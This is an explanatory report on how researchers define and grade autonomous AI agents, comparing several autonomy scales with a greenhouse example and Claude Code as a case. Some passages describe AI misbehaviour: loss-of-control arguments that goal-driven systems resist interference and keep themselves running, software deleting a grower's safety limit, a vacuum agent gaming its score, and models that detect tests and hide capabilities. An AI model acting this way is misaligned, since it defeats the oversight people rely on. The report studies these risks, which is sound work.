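# Autonomous AI entities: what acting independently of humans would require, and what has been shown

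## What is meant by an autonomous AI entity

An autonomous AI entity is an AI system that starts interactions with people or other systems, gathers information, builds what it needs to act, and improves its own performance. The phrase is not a settled technical term. Researchers more often write about "AI agents" or "autonomous agents", and they disagree about what "autonomous" and "agent" mean.

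Suppose a tomato grower installs software to look after a greenhouse. The simplest version answers a question about watering. A second version runs the pumps. A third writes to a supplier about a failing pump without being asked. A fourth designs a better pump and rewrites its own controller, the program that decides when to water. All four could use the same AI model. They differ in the software around the model and in what the grower lets them do.

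### From answering to acting

An input-output system returns one output for each input and does nothing in between. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce plausible continuations. When the grower asks one how much water tomato plants need in July, it returns a paragraph and then does nothing until the grower types again. Wooldridge's *Intelligent Agents*, an introductory chapter from well before the era of language models, calls programs that take an input *x* and return an output *f*(*x*) "functional systems". Its standard example is the compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions that a machine can run.

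Wooldridge points out that such programs assume their surroundings won't change while they run and that the reason for running them will still hold when they finish. These assumptions are harmless when a program answers a question about July, but not when it does the watering itself, because clouds arrive, pipes block and the grower picks the crop.

An AI agent deals with such changes by working in a loop, observing the result of each action before it chooses the next. If the moisture sensor in one bed reads 18 percent against a target of 30, the software runs the pump for four minutes and then reads the sensor again. At 27 percent, another minute will probably do. If the reading is still 18 percent, the water went somewhere else, and the software should check the flow meter instead of pumping more. As Wooldridge notes, the same action in apparently identical circumstances can have quite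 different effects, so a plan that nobody revises will eventually fail. An AI agent is therefore an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using what it observes after each one.

A language model cannot run this loop alone, because it only takes in and produces text. The software around the model, called a scaffold, gives it memory, tools and repeated turns. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as "read the moisture sensor", "run pump 2" or "send an email". The scaffold lists these functions in the model's input, and the model outputs the name of one and the values to use (pump 2, four minutes). The scaffold, which is mostly ordinary code, then runs that function and adds the result to the model's next input.

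Repeated turns require little code. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), a post from a company that hosts AI models, reduces the core of a multi-step agent to a single line, which executes the next step as long as the model's output indicates that there is more to do. Memory takes more care, because the model has no record of last Tuesday unless the scaffold stores one and puts the relevant part back into the input. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, describes one useful form, episodic memory, which keeps particular events so that an agent can reuse sequences of actions that worked before. With it, the greenhouse software could retrieve that this bed drains slowly and that a second short watering fixed the problem in June.

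*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an AI agent as a compound software system that contains one or more models. An experiment on an agent therefore measures a model together with the software around it, called a scaffold, and the same model may do better or worse in a different scaffold.

### Why a thermostat counts as an agent

The best-known definition is much wider than this. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as "perceiving its environment through sensors ...". The sensors may be cameras or incoming keystrokes, and the actuators may be motors or outgoing network packets. An agent's behaviour is then a function, *f* : *P*\* → *A*, from everything it has perceived so far to an action. Here *P*\* is the set of all possible sequences of observations and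 *A* is the set of available actions.

A thermostat, an example Wooldridge works through, fits the textbook definition. It has a sensor for the room temperature, two possible signals (too cold or acceptable), two actions (heating on or heating off), and two rules that connect them. Its environment is also uncertain, because the heating may not warm the room if the door is open. The definition doesn't require *f* to be complicated, to use more than the latest observation, or to change with experience.

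Russell and Norvig accept that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that displays "4" after someone enters "2 + 2 =", though they write that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They offer the concept of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. This is reasonable for a textbook, but it means that calling a system an agent gives almost no information about its independence.

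Narrower definitions do not agree with one another. Lassiter and Bent compare two from companies. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks on a user's behalf, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. A greenhouse controller without a language model could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. The OECD post *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* also distinguishes AI agents from "agentic AI", which generally means several co-ordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods.

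The working definition above excludes the plain thermostat because following two fixed rules does not make something an AI system. The boundary is still unclear, since Hugging Face counts smart thermostats, which adjust to patterns in residents' behaviour, as AI agents. Several groups have responded by grading systems on scales instead of sorting them into two categories.

### The four capacities

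*Initiating interactions* requires initiative, which means starting an activity or interaction that no one asked for at that moment. A program that monitors a company's servers might message an engineer because a disk is filling up, or a hospital delivery robot might stop a nurse to report a blocked corridor. Read literally, the definition also covers a thermostat that switches on the heating, so starting something is only weak evidence of autonomy. The evidence is stronger when the action is far from anything the designer specified. For example, greenhouse software that messages a supplier is stronger evidence if nobody wrote a rule about suppliers than if the grower set up an automatic reorder.

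Russell and Norvig use *gathering information* to mean acting to change what an agent will perceive next, such as looking both ways before crossing a road, rather than just receiving information. A software agent does this when it runs a program just to see where it fails, as does a robot vacuum cleaner when it explores an unfamiliar floor. The greenhouse software would do it by running a pump for ten seconds, too briefly to water anything, to find out whether the flow meter moves.

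*Building mechanisms* covers anything the system makes to act further, whether a program, a tool, another agent or a physical device. An agent that writes a script to combine three weather forecasts has built a mechanism, and so has a robotic system that designs a bracket, prints it and fits it to its own arm. Physical devices are harder to make without people. The greenhouse software can run a script seconds after writing it, but its new pump needs materials, a machine to make the parts and someone or something to install it. If the software designs the pump but sends the drawings to a workshop, people have done part of the work.

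*Self-improvement* means that a system changes its own code, tools, training or memory so that it performs better. An agent might rewrite the instructions in its scaffold, try both versions on a set of tasks and keep the one that completes more of them. A robot arm might practise a grasp and retrain its controller on the results. By contrast, the sphex wasp that Russell and Norvig describe can observe and act, but it never changes its plan. It drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and then comes out to drag the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of interventions. Greenhouse software that only runs the pumps could fail in the same way every hot afternoon, whereas a version that rewrites its controller to water before the heat, and then compares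 the plants, has improved itself.

### What "independent" can mean

People who call a system independent may mean that nobody supervises it, that it starts tasks without being asked, or that its goals are its own. The greenhouse shows that a system can easily have some of these properties without the others.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system operates without human involvement. (Russell and Norvig use the word differently, for an agent's reliance on its own observations rather than its designer's prior knowledge.) Software that runs a greenhouse's pumps all summer while the grower is abroad has a great deal of autonomy, even if it only waters the plants. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that developers can set autonomy separately from capability. They also distinguish it from the range of actions open to an agent. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy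 if it runs continuously in the background with no user watching. An agent with many tools that stops to request feedback has less autonomy, though it can do far more. Similarly, the grower could reduce the greenhouse software's autonomy by requiring approval for every pump run, without making the software less capable.

Software can take the initiative and still be closely supervised. The software might draft the message to the supplier unprompted, then hold it until the grower approves. Hugging Face similarly separates initiative from supervision, listing "proactivity" as its own dimension, with the example of a system that monitors a refrigerator and buys food without the owner's knowledge. In Wooldridge's account, intelligent agents also take the initiative, but to meet design objectives that come from someone else.

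A self-chosen goal is one that the system adopted itself and that is not a step towards a goal someone gave it. The message to the supplier does not qualify, because the pump has to work to water the crop the grower wanted. The better pump and the new controller would be impressive, but they would also be steps towards growing that crop.

A system can behave strangely while pursuing exactly the goal its designer gave it. Russell and Norvig imagine a vacuum-cleaning agent that is scored by the amount of dirt it picks up. It can maximise its score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it back on the floor and cleaning it up again. An onlooker might mistake this for a purpose of the machine's own. To establish that a system chose its own goal, an investigator would have to rule out this kind of explanation, which is much harder than showing that the system worked unsupervised or started a task unprompted.

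A system can also have the four capacities without being independent in any of these senses. If a grower requested the new pump, inspected every drawing and approved each line of the new controller, the software would have built a mechanism and improved itself under full supervision.

Writers on catastrophic risk worry mainly that systems with both the capacities and the independence could lead to loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that a system that pursues its goals strongly enough is likely to gather resources, keep itself running and resist interference, since these help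 with almost any goal. Information, new tools and self-improvement would make such a tendency more effective, and removing supervision would remove the points at which a person might notice it. For example, software that rewrites its own greenhouse controller could delete the pressure limit that the grower had set, whereas software that only answers questions could cause a flood only if the grower followed its bad advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published later in the year, pointed to early signs that highly autonomous, general-purpose, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern.

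### Kinds of evidence

Definitions and scales can show that two properties are distinct, as the calculator agent example does for autonomy and range of action, but not that any existing system has either property.

Theoretical work starts from assumptions about an agent and derives what the agent would need or tend to do. It can cover systems that nobody has built, but its conclusions are only as good as its assumptions. Uuk and colleagues caution that weak experimental results do not refute the theoretical arguments for loss of control, since the behaviour may appear only in systems more capable than any yet tested.

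Experiments can establish what a particular system did under known conditions and how often, but they do not by themselves establish whether it would do the same elsewhere. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of properties relevant to loss of control on whether they measured the intended property, covered its full range, and produced findings that would carry over to real use. None scored high on the last criterion. Measuring the intended property can also be difficult, since a test of whether a model has knowledge about itself may only detect text that it memorised in training. Uuk and colleagues rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a grade for the strength of the evidence, not a probability, and is based on systems available up to mid-2025. Tests can err in either direction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tests before release often seem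 to overstate a system's practical usefulness, but models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected.

Observing deployed systems is more realistic than running experiments, but it gives researchers less control over the conditions. An outsider who reads about a striking incident seldom has the system's full instructions, or a count of the uneventful runs that would show how common such incidents are. Uuk and colleagues add that people might be unable to detect the most severe incidents or trace them to their source.

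Experts can judge questions that no one can yet test, such as how soon a capacity will arrive or how dangerous it would be. Their judgements show what informed people believe and how widely they differ. But experts form their views largely from the same theory, experiments and incidents, so their agreement is not an independent measurement.

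## Scales that run from input-output systems to fully autonomous agents

Engineers graded the autonomy of machines long before language models existed. In a 1978 report on undersea teleoperators (machines that a person operates from a distance), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels for dividing control between a human and a computer. Parasuraman and colleagues later extended the scale to four separate functions of human-machine interaction. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) still maps its own five levels onto the original ten.

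The other source for these scales is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars. At level 0 the driver does everything, and at level 1 a single automated system assists. At level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car handles all the driving in certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver in those conditions, and at level 5 it needs no driver in any conditions. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt these levels to AI agents in general.

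Driving suits a single scale because the task stays the same from level 0 to level 5, and only the driver's share shrinks. An AI agent's task can vary. The greenhouse software might water a bed, write to a supplier or design a pump, and the grower could supervise each task differently. Anyone who grades AI agents therefore has to decide what to grade, and the main proposals differ on this.

### Grading control

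*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of a program's flow the model controls, meaning which steps run, how, and for how long. In a "simple processor", the model controls none of this. For example, greenhouse software might send the model a question and print the reply. In a "router", the model chooses between branches that a developer wrote, such as watering now or waiting until evening. In a "tool call", it also picks the function and the values, so it can run pump 2 for four minutes. In a "multi-step agent", it also decides whether to take another step. In a "fully autonomous agent", the highest level, the model writes new code that the system then runs.

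An inspector could often place a system on this scale by reading its source code, which is safe and takes little effort. But Feng, McDonald and Zhang object in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that code inspection does not capture how an agent and its user interact.

The top level is also very broad. Greenhouse software that writes and runs three lines of code to average the day's temperatures would qualify, even if the grower approved every run. Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a fully autonomous agent writes and executes code "beyond predefined constraints". They oppose building such agents because this freedom could let a system override human control. A coding agent confined to a sealed-off computer is fully autonomous under their table of levels, but arguably not under the narrower definition.

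Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade an agent's autonomy from L1 to L5 by the role left to the user. Their example is an agent asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, with the same model and tools at every level. At L1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and calls on the agent for searches or summaries. At L2 the user is a *collaborator*, who divides the work with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. At L3 the user is a *consultant*, who gives preferences and expertise when asked while the agent does most of the planning, and who may have no direct way to take over. At L4 the user is an *approver*, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At L5 the user is an *observer*, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

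Neighbouring levels can differ only slightly. Before writing the report, the L3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while the L4 agent proposes a bullet-pointed document and asks the user to approve it. The difference between L4 and L5 may also matter less than it appears. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that an L4 agent that could earn money after a single approval would pose similar risks to an L5 agent that earned money on its own. They also worry that users who approve many actions will stop paying attention.

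*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) uses a scale closer to the driving levels. At L0 a factory arm repeats a fixed sequence even if the part it should pick up is missing. At L1 a grammar checker suggests corrections, and at L2 a robot vacuum cleans a room alone but needs a person's help with new obstacles. The important change comes at L3, where the agent decides when to hand control back. A surgical robot at this level can stitch a wound by itself but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. At L4 a warehouse robot works continuously inside a fenced facility, where supervisors can override it. At L5 a digital agronomist plans a farm's planting, irrigation and harvesting from satellite and sensor data, directs the machinery and revises its long-term strategy without human oversight.

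Reaching L3 requires an agent to recognise the limits of its own competence, so a system can do a great deal and still remain at L2. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied language-model agents that sent emails, managed files and ran commands on a computer. It places them at L2 because, although they acted alone on sub-tasks, they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when they should defer to their owner.

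Mirsky also gives a parallel scale for disobedience, which helps separate autonomy from self-chosen goals. Every agent above L0 has a "persistent mission", a goal it is inherently meant to achieve. A guide robot that refuses an order to cross in front of a car disobeys its user but serves its mission of keeping the user safe. An L4 agent might break its operating constraints, as when the warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to carry explosive materials away from a fire. Disobedience means rejecting the whole mission only at L5. So the digital agronomist can be fully autonomous and still only grow the crops its owners wanted.

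### Grading several properties at once

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system four grades, all from 0 to 5. The autonomy grades follow the levels of driving automation, from A.0 for a system that can act only as its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates to A.5 for one that performs all tasks without oversight or control. For goal complexity, a system at GC.1 pursues a single goal directly. At GC.4 it must balance and order many difficult subgoals, and at GC.5 it can also generate its own goal structures and interpret vague objectives. Generality runs from G.1, a single task, to G.5, the full range of human cognitive tasks.

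Their remaining grade, efficacy, depends both on how much an agent can change its environment and on what kind of environment it is. In a simulated environment, such as a computer game, someone can often reset the state. In a mediated environment the agent affects the world only through people, as a chatbot does when it gives advice. In a physical environment the agent acts on objects directly. An agent that can only observe gets E.0 everywhere. The other grades in their matrix fit a simple sum:

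*E* = *i* + *e*

Here *i* is 1, 2 or 3 for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact, and *e* is 0, 1 or 2 for a simulated, mediated or physical environment. A robot with constrained impact on physical objects therefore scores 3 (1 + 2), the same as an agent with comprehensive control of a simulated world (3 + 0). This equivalence is hard to defend as a general rule, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the weights may need to change for particular uses.

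Computer networks fit poorly into the three environments. An agent that deletes a company's customer database hasn't handled a physical object or acted through a human intermediary, but the company may be unable to restore the data. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, considered together with its tools, a grade of E.3. They describe its environment as primarily mediated, but say it has some capacity to act more directly through other software. Agents that do most of their work by running commands usually act directly.

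*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) grades how far a system's behaviour is self-directed. The levels are dormant (0), responsive (1), conditioned (2), contextual (3), self-directed (4) and sovereign (5). A chatbot that replies only to messages is responsive, and a program that sends an email every Monday is conditioned. A contextual system adapts to its surroundings. A self-directed system starts activities because of its own internal state, and a sovereign one sets and revises its own goals. Presgraves applies these levels to seven areas: thinking without a prompt, persistence over time, use of tools and surroundings, social behaviour, creative work, self-awareness and goal formation. Presgraves grades all seven, including self-awareness, only on observable behaviour and takes no position on consciousness.

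Each area gets two grades, one for when a user has engaged the system and one for when it is idle. Greenhouse software that diagnoses a broken pump during a conversation but does nothing afterwards would get a good engaged grade and an idle grade of zero. To reach level 4 while idle, a system must remain active without any prompt, scheduled trigger or outside event.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

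*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers organisations a procedure for deciding how much autonomy to allow, which none of the scales above provides. The procedure, which they developed at ExxonMobil, uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for what the organisation allows.

| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns results when called | Carries out a local task when a person invokes it |
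| 2 | Helps people make decisions | Gives advice, and people act on it |
| 3 | Plans and completes tasks that people define | Acts under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse the action, or other safeguards |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Runs an entire operation, monitoring and adapting | Makes and carries out decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

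Reviewers assess capability first, and the result sets an upper limit on the permission level. They then lower the level if they judge the risk unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They grade its capability C4 because it can work through the whole process from a single request, but the company keeps its permission at A3 because an ungoverned repair job could corrupt other systems that use the data. The system's components are only C3 on their own, so Zheng and colleagues recommend grading the combined system. The other system helps engineers interpret field reports and choose equipment for oil and gas wells. Its capability is C3 and its permission is A2, because a bad choice of equipment is hard to undo once it is down the well.

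*ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, explains the distinction in terms of where a system operates. A robot that can work autonomously in a warehouse should not automatically have the same freedom in a care home. The proposal treats the robot's capability as the same in both places. That assumption does not always hold for software agents, whose capability depends on the scaffold as well as the model, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note. An organisation that adds a tool to an agent therefore needs to assess its capability again.

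### One coding agent on every scale

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic that can edit files and run commands. Suppose a developer asks it to fix a bug. It may edit the project and run tests without asking, but it needs approval before publishing the fix, and the developer can restore earlier versions of every file. The table combines published grades with placements that follow from the scales' definitions.

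| Scale | What it grades | Claude Code's place | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control of program flow | Highest of five levels | Definition: it writes and runs new code |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user's role | L4, approver | Definition; the paper puts the coding agents Devin and SWE-agent at L4 |
| Mirsky | Independence, including when to hand back control | L2 or L3 | Definition: depends on whether it recognises its own limits |
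| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | A.3, E.3, GC.4, G.3 | Published grades for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a much older system |
| Presgraves | Self-directed behaviour, out of 5 | 2.29 engaged, 0.57 idle | Published grades for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability and permission | C4, A3 | Published capability for the most advanced coding tools; permission from the definition |

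The same agent is at the top of one scale and near the bottom of another, without contradiction. If the developer started approving every command, Claude Code would remain at the highest level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because its model would still write the code that runs. It would drop several levels on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, where approval before each action is characteristic of L1. Its capability would still be C4. Replacing the model with a much worse one and removing all the approvals would lower Claude Code's capability but raise its autonomy on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale.

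Placement on Mirsky's scale is the least certain, because an agent's settings don't show whether it recognises its own limits. *Agents of Chaos* interprets L3 as requiring the agent to monitor those limits and start the handover when appropriate, so stopping after an error is not enough. Claude Code might do this well when a password is missing but badly when it has misunderstood what the developer wanted. The same agent would then belong at both L2 and L3 on a single project.

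The low idle score reflects what Claude Code does when nobody has given it a task, and Presgraves attributes all of that activity to schedules that users set up. Both scores are averages over seven areas, and the grades vary widely between areas. While engaged, Claude Code gets 4 for its use of tools and surroundings but only 1 for persistence over time and 1 for social behaviour. Presgraves considers the separate grades more meaningful than the averages, because averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. He graded Claude Code from documentation, with no second rater, and he developed the highest-scoring system in his comparison, so the figures are best treated as provisional.

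The highest levels differ too. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* put two research systems at L5 in June 2025, and Mitchell and colleagues' table would put any agent that writes and runs a script at its highest level. L5 in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* includes an off-switch, whereas A.5 in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme rules out oversight and control. In Zheng and colleagues' A5, humans set the policies. Presgraves's highest level requires a system to set its own goals, and he found no system near it. A claim that an agent is "fully autonomous" therefore means little unless it specifies the scale.

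### Whether one line is enough

Autonomy, capability and the other properties people care about need not rise together, so a single scale from input-output systems to fully autonomous agents can't always reflect them all. The unsupervised calculator agent described earlier is more autonomous than a coding agent that needs approval for every command, but it is less capable.

If several grades are added together to place systems on a single scale, the ranking depends on how each grade is weighted, and the grades themselves don't determine the weights. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade a Waymo self-driving car A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools A.3, E.3, GC.4 and G.3. With equal weights, the car totals 14 and Claude 13. If generality (G) counts three times, the totals become 18 and 19, and the order reverses.

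The level of autonomy can vary within a single project. The nine core contributors to *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open language model, rated how much responsibility AI agents could take on in 11 kinds of research and development work. Their scale ran from L1, where AI assists with individual steps, to L5, where it also chooses the research objectives. Experimentation and deployment reached L4. The design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm was at L2 and never rose above L3. These ratings are the contributors' opinions of their own project, so the exact levels deserve some caution. The differences between them are more informative, because the same people used the same scale for every kind of work.

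There is a practical case for keeping scales simple. Zheng and colleagues point out that lawyers and risk specialists have to use them alongside engineers, and that people may apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends a single autonomy framework for AI systems that do science, to replace several overlapping ones. The framework's six levels describe how much humans intervene in the research, and it requires separate reports of capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. It seems reasonable to use a single scale for how much people intervene in a particular kind of task, as long as nobody also treats it as a measure of ability or danger.

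Separating only two properties leaves some problems. In Zheng and colleagues' framework, a system's permission level cannot exceed its capability level, so a C1 tool can never have more than A1. The calculator agent shows that this rule does not describe all existing systems, though it may be sensible advice for an oil company. The framework also makes reversibility part of permission, since supervised agents at A3 can act without approval if someone can reverse the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses separate scales for who reviews an agent's work and for what its actions can reach, and it treats reversibility as a property of the action itself. This is clearer, because if the greenhouse software drains the water tank, the water is lost even if the grower approved the action beforehand.

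### Which properties researchers can measure

A level such as "high autonomy" is a measurement only if different people can apply it and get the same answer. Lassiter and Bent collected ways to evaluate agents along five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence (remaining logically consistent over time). Most of the many formulas in their survey come from individual proposals, and the survey does not establish that other researchers have adopted them.

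Navigation, which is part of environmental interaction, has the nearest thing to an accepted measure. Lassiter and Bent report that navigation benchmarks typically differ from one model to another except for one shared metric, success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *Sᵢ* · *ℓᵢ* / max(*pᵢ*, *ℓᵢ*)

*N* is the number of attempts. *Sᵢ* is 1 if attempt *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails, *ℓᵢ* is the length of the shortest route, and *pᵢ* is the length of the route the agent took. Suppose a delivery robot makes three trips, each with a shortest route of 10 metres. It takes the shortest route on the first trip and scores 1. On the second, it travels 20 metres to its destination and scores 0.5. It never arrives on the third and scores 0. Its SPL is the average of these scores, 0.5. Two laboratories with the same recordings and the same definition of success would calculate the same SPL.

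Researchers can also measure tool use by counting how often an agent selects the correct tool with the correct values, and task completion by the share of tasks it completes, although someone must first decide what counts as correct. They can measure consistency by repeating a task and comparing the outcomes.

Most measures of autonomy are competing sets of levels. Besides the scales above, Lassiter and Bent include one by Morris and colleagues, which grades the AI's role as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent, and one from the OECD. The OECD's levels depend on whether a human takes every action, approves the system's actions, can stop them, or has no involvement. The main formula that directly measures human involvement is the intervention rate, the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in. A related measure divides total interventions by total steps.

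A low intervention rate could mean that the agent needed little help or that the supervisor missed its mistakes. An agent with no supervisor would have a rate of zero however badly it performed. The rate is useful for comparing agents only when their supervisors apply the same rules about when to step in.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose an "assisted evaluation" that would control this better. An agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold *T*, it gets L5. Otherwise a user gives approvals, as at L4, then advice, as at L3, and so on until the agent reaches *T*. The grade is therefore the highest level of autonomy at which the agent succeeds. Because this may take several rounds, they suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects the agent to get.

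The property they define is how far an agent's *design* lets it operate without a user, but the grade from this procedure also depends on capability, which the scale was supposed to exclude. A poor agent designed to run alone would fail the round without help and get a lower grade, even though nobody would help it in actual use. The grade also depends on the tasks and on *T*. With easy sums the calculator agent would get L5, while a capable coding agent tested on difficult repairs might get L3.

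Goal complexity and generality are harder still to measure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest gauging goal complexity by the length of the tasks an agent can complete, relative to human effort. Their levels of generality depend on an agent "mastering" tasks, and Lassiter and Bent object that the scale never specifies what mastery requires. For efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention "empowerment", a measure from 0 to 1 of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. They draw boundaries between constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact at 0.33 and 0.67, but place their four example systems by judgement instead of calculating the value.

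The survey includes several formulas for temporal coherence, all from McCants. One of these, the hysteresis index, is the average distance between a system's internal states when it receives the same test input at two different times. Lassiter and Bent interpret a low value as a sign of instability. As written, however, the formula gives a low value when the two states are nearly identical, which seems to indicate stability. Researchers need to resolve problems like this before they can treat such a formula as an accepted measure.

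### The capacities that the scales leave out

Most of the scales concern supervision or control, so they cover the four capacities of an autonomous AI entity only in part.

| Scale | Initiating interactions | Gathering information | Building mechanisms | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Left out | Left out | Programs, at the top level | Left out |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
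| Mirsky | Only requests for a human to take over, from L3 | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Presgraves | Included | Partly, as monitoring | Partly, as creative work | Partly, at the top level |
| Zheng and colleagues | Left out above A1 | Partly, as perception and monitoring | Left out | Partly, as adaptation |

An entry of "left out" means that the capacity does not determine the level, though an agent could still have it. For example, Feng, McDonald and Zhang allow an L1 agent to suggest searches without being asked, as long as the user approves them. An agent can therefore take initiative at their lowest level, while an L5 agent might start work only on request. They define a user as whoever makes the initial request, so every agent on their scale has someone to start it. The sample code for the fully autonomous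 agent in Mitchell and colleagues' table also takes a user's request as its input.

Presgraves grades initiative most directly, in social behaviour and during idle periods. Lassiter and Bent also include a "volition" scale by Chiappetta and Mahari, which runs from 0 for a system that depends entirely on prompts to 4 for one that sustains self-directed activity across different contexts. At level 3, a system independently starts multi-step plans or uses tools. An agent working on a task that someone gave it could also do this, so a high volition grade alone would not show that the system started the task.

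None of the six scales has a separate level for actions that a system takes to learn something. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give systems that only observe a zero for efficacy because they don't affect their surroundings. This makes sense for grading causal impact, but a system that searched thousands of public records without changing any of them might get the lowest efficacy grade however much it learned.

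Mitchell and colleagues' scale includes writing new code as a way of building mechanisms, and two of the permission scales include the use of other agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lets a system delegate limited authority to subordinates at its highest level, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) introduces delegation at the fifth of its six levels. Delegating to an existing agent differs from creating one, however. No scale here has a level for making a physical device. The highest efficacy grade concerns control over physical surroundings, which a system could exercise using only machines built by people.

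Self-improvement appears mainly at the top of Presgraves's scale, where a system modifies its own cognitive architecture. This placement is odd because an agent with no goals of its own could rewrite its scaffold on a developer's instructions. Zheng and colleagues include adaptation at C5 but do not require a system to change its code or training. They suggest that organisations more concerned with learning and self-improvement could add more capability levels.

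## When an agent counts as acting independently of humans

The scales grade how much people are involved in a system's work. Other researchers have asked what a program must have to count as acting on its own at all. Much of this work dates from the mid-1990s, when programs that sorted email and searched for information led to arguments about how an agent differed from any other program.

### Definitions from the 1990s

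Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings listed four properties of agents in *Intelligent Agents*, a 1995 survey with the same title as the two textbook chapters discussed earlier. An agent has *autonomy* if it operates without direct intervention from people or other systems and has some control over its actions and internal state. It has *social ability* if it communicates with other agents, *reactivity* if it notices changes in its surroundings and responds in time, and *pro-activeness* if it also takes the initiative in pursuing goals.

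Working without people is one of the easier properties on this list to satisfy. A program that displays an icon whenever an email arrives does so without human help. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, a later survey, classes such a program as autonomous but not as an agent, because it cannot act flexibly. It has one response to an email and does nothing on its own initiative. A thermostat would not count as an agent for the same reason.

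Wooldridge and Jennings also describe a stronger notion of agency, which uses words normally kept for people, such as "belief" and "intention". They borrow an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who pointed out that a light switch can be coherently described as a very cooperative agent. It transmits current whenever it believes that someone wants current, and people communicate their wishes by flicking it. This description adds nothing, since everyone already understands how a switch works. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires such words. This definition excludes the switch, but it makes agency depend on what the observer knows. If an engineer found a simple mechanical account of the greenhouse software, the software would stop being an agent, even though its behaviour and the grower's control over it had not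 changed.

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and so affects what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because the payslips it prints don't normally alter its next input, and because it stops after each run until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker doesn't qualify either, though one that corrects mistakes as the user types might. A language model that answers one question resembles the payroll program, but one inside a scaffold, where it runs a command and then reads the result, is more like the spell checker that corrects mistakes during typing.

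Thermostats and bacteria also meet Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, which they accept as a risk of proposing any definition. The word "own" in "its own agenda" matters more for independence. A system's agenda can consist of evolved drives, as in animals, or of goals set by a designer, so it is the system's own as long as the system acts on it, whoever wrote it. Franklin and Graesser treat the power to stop an agent as a separate matter, noting that a human can usually shut an agent down but may be unable to stop a program that moves between machines on the Internet.

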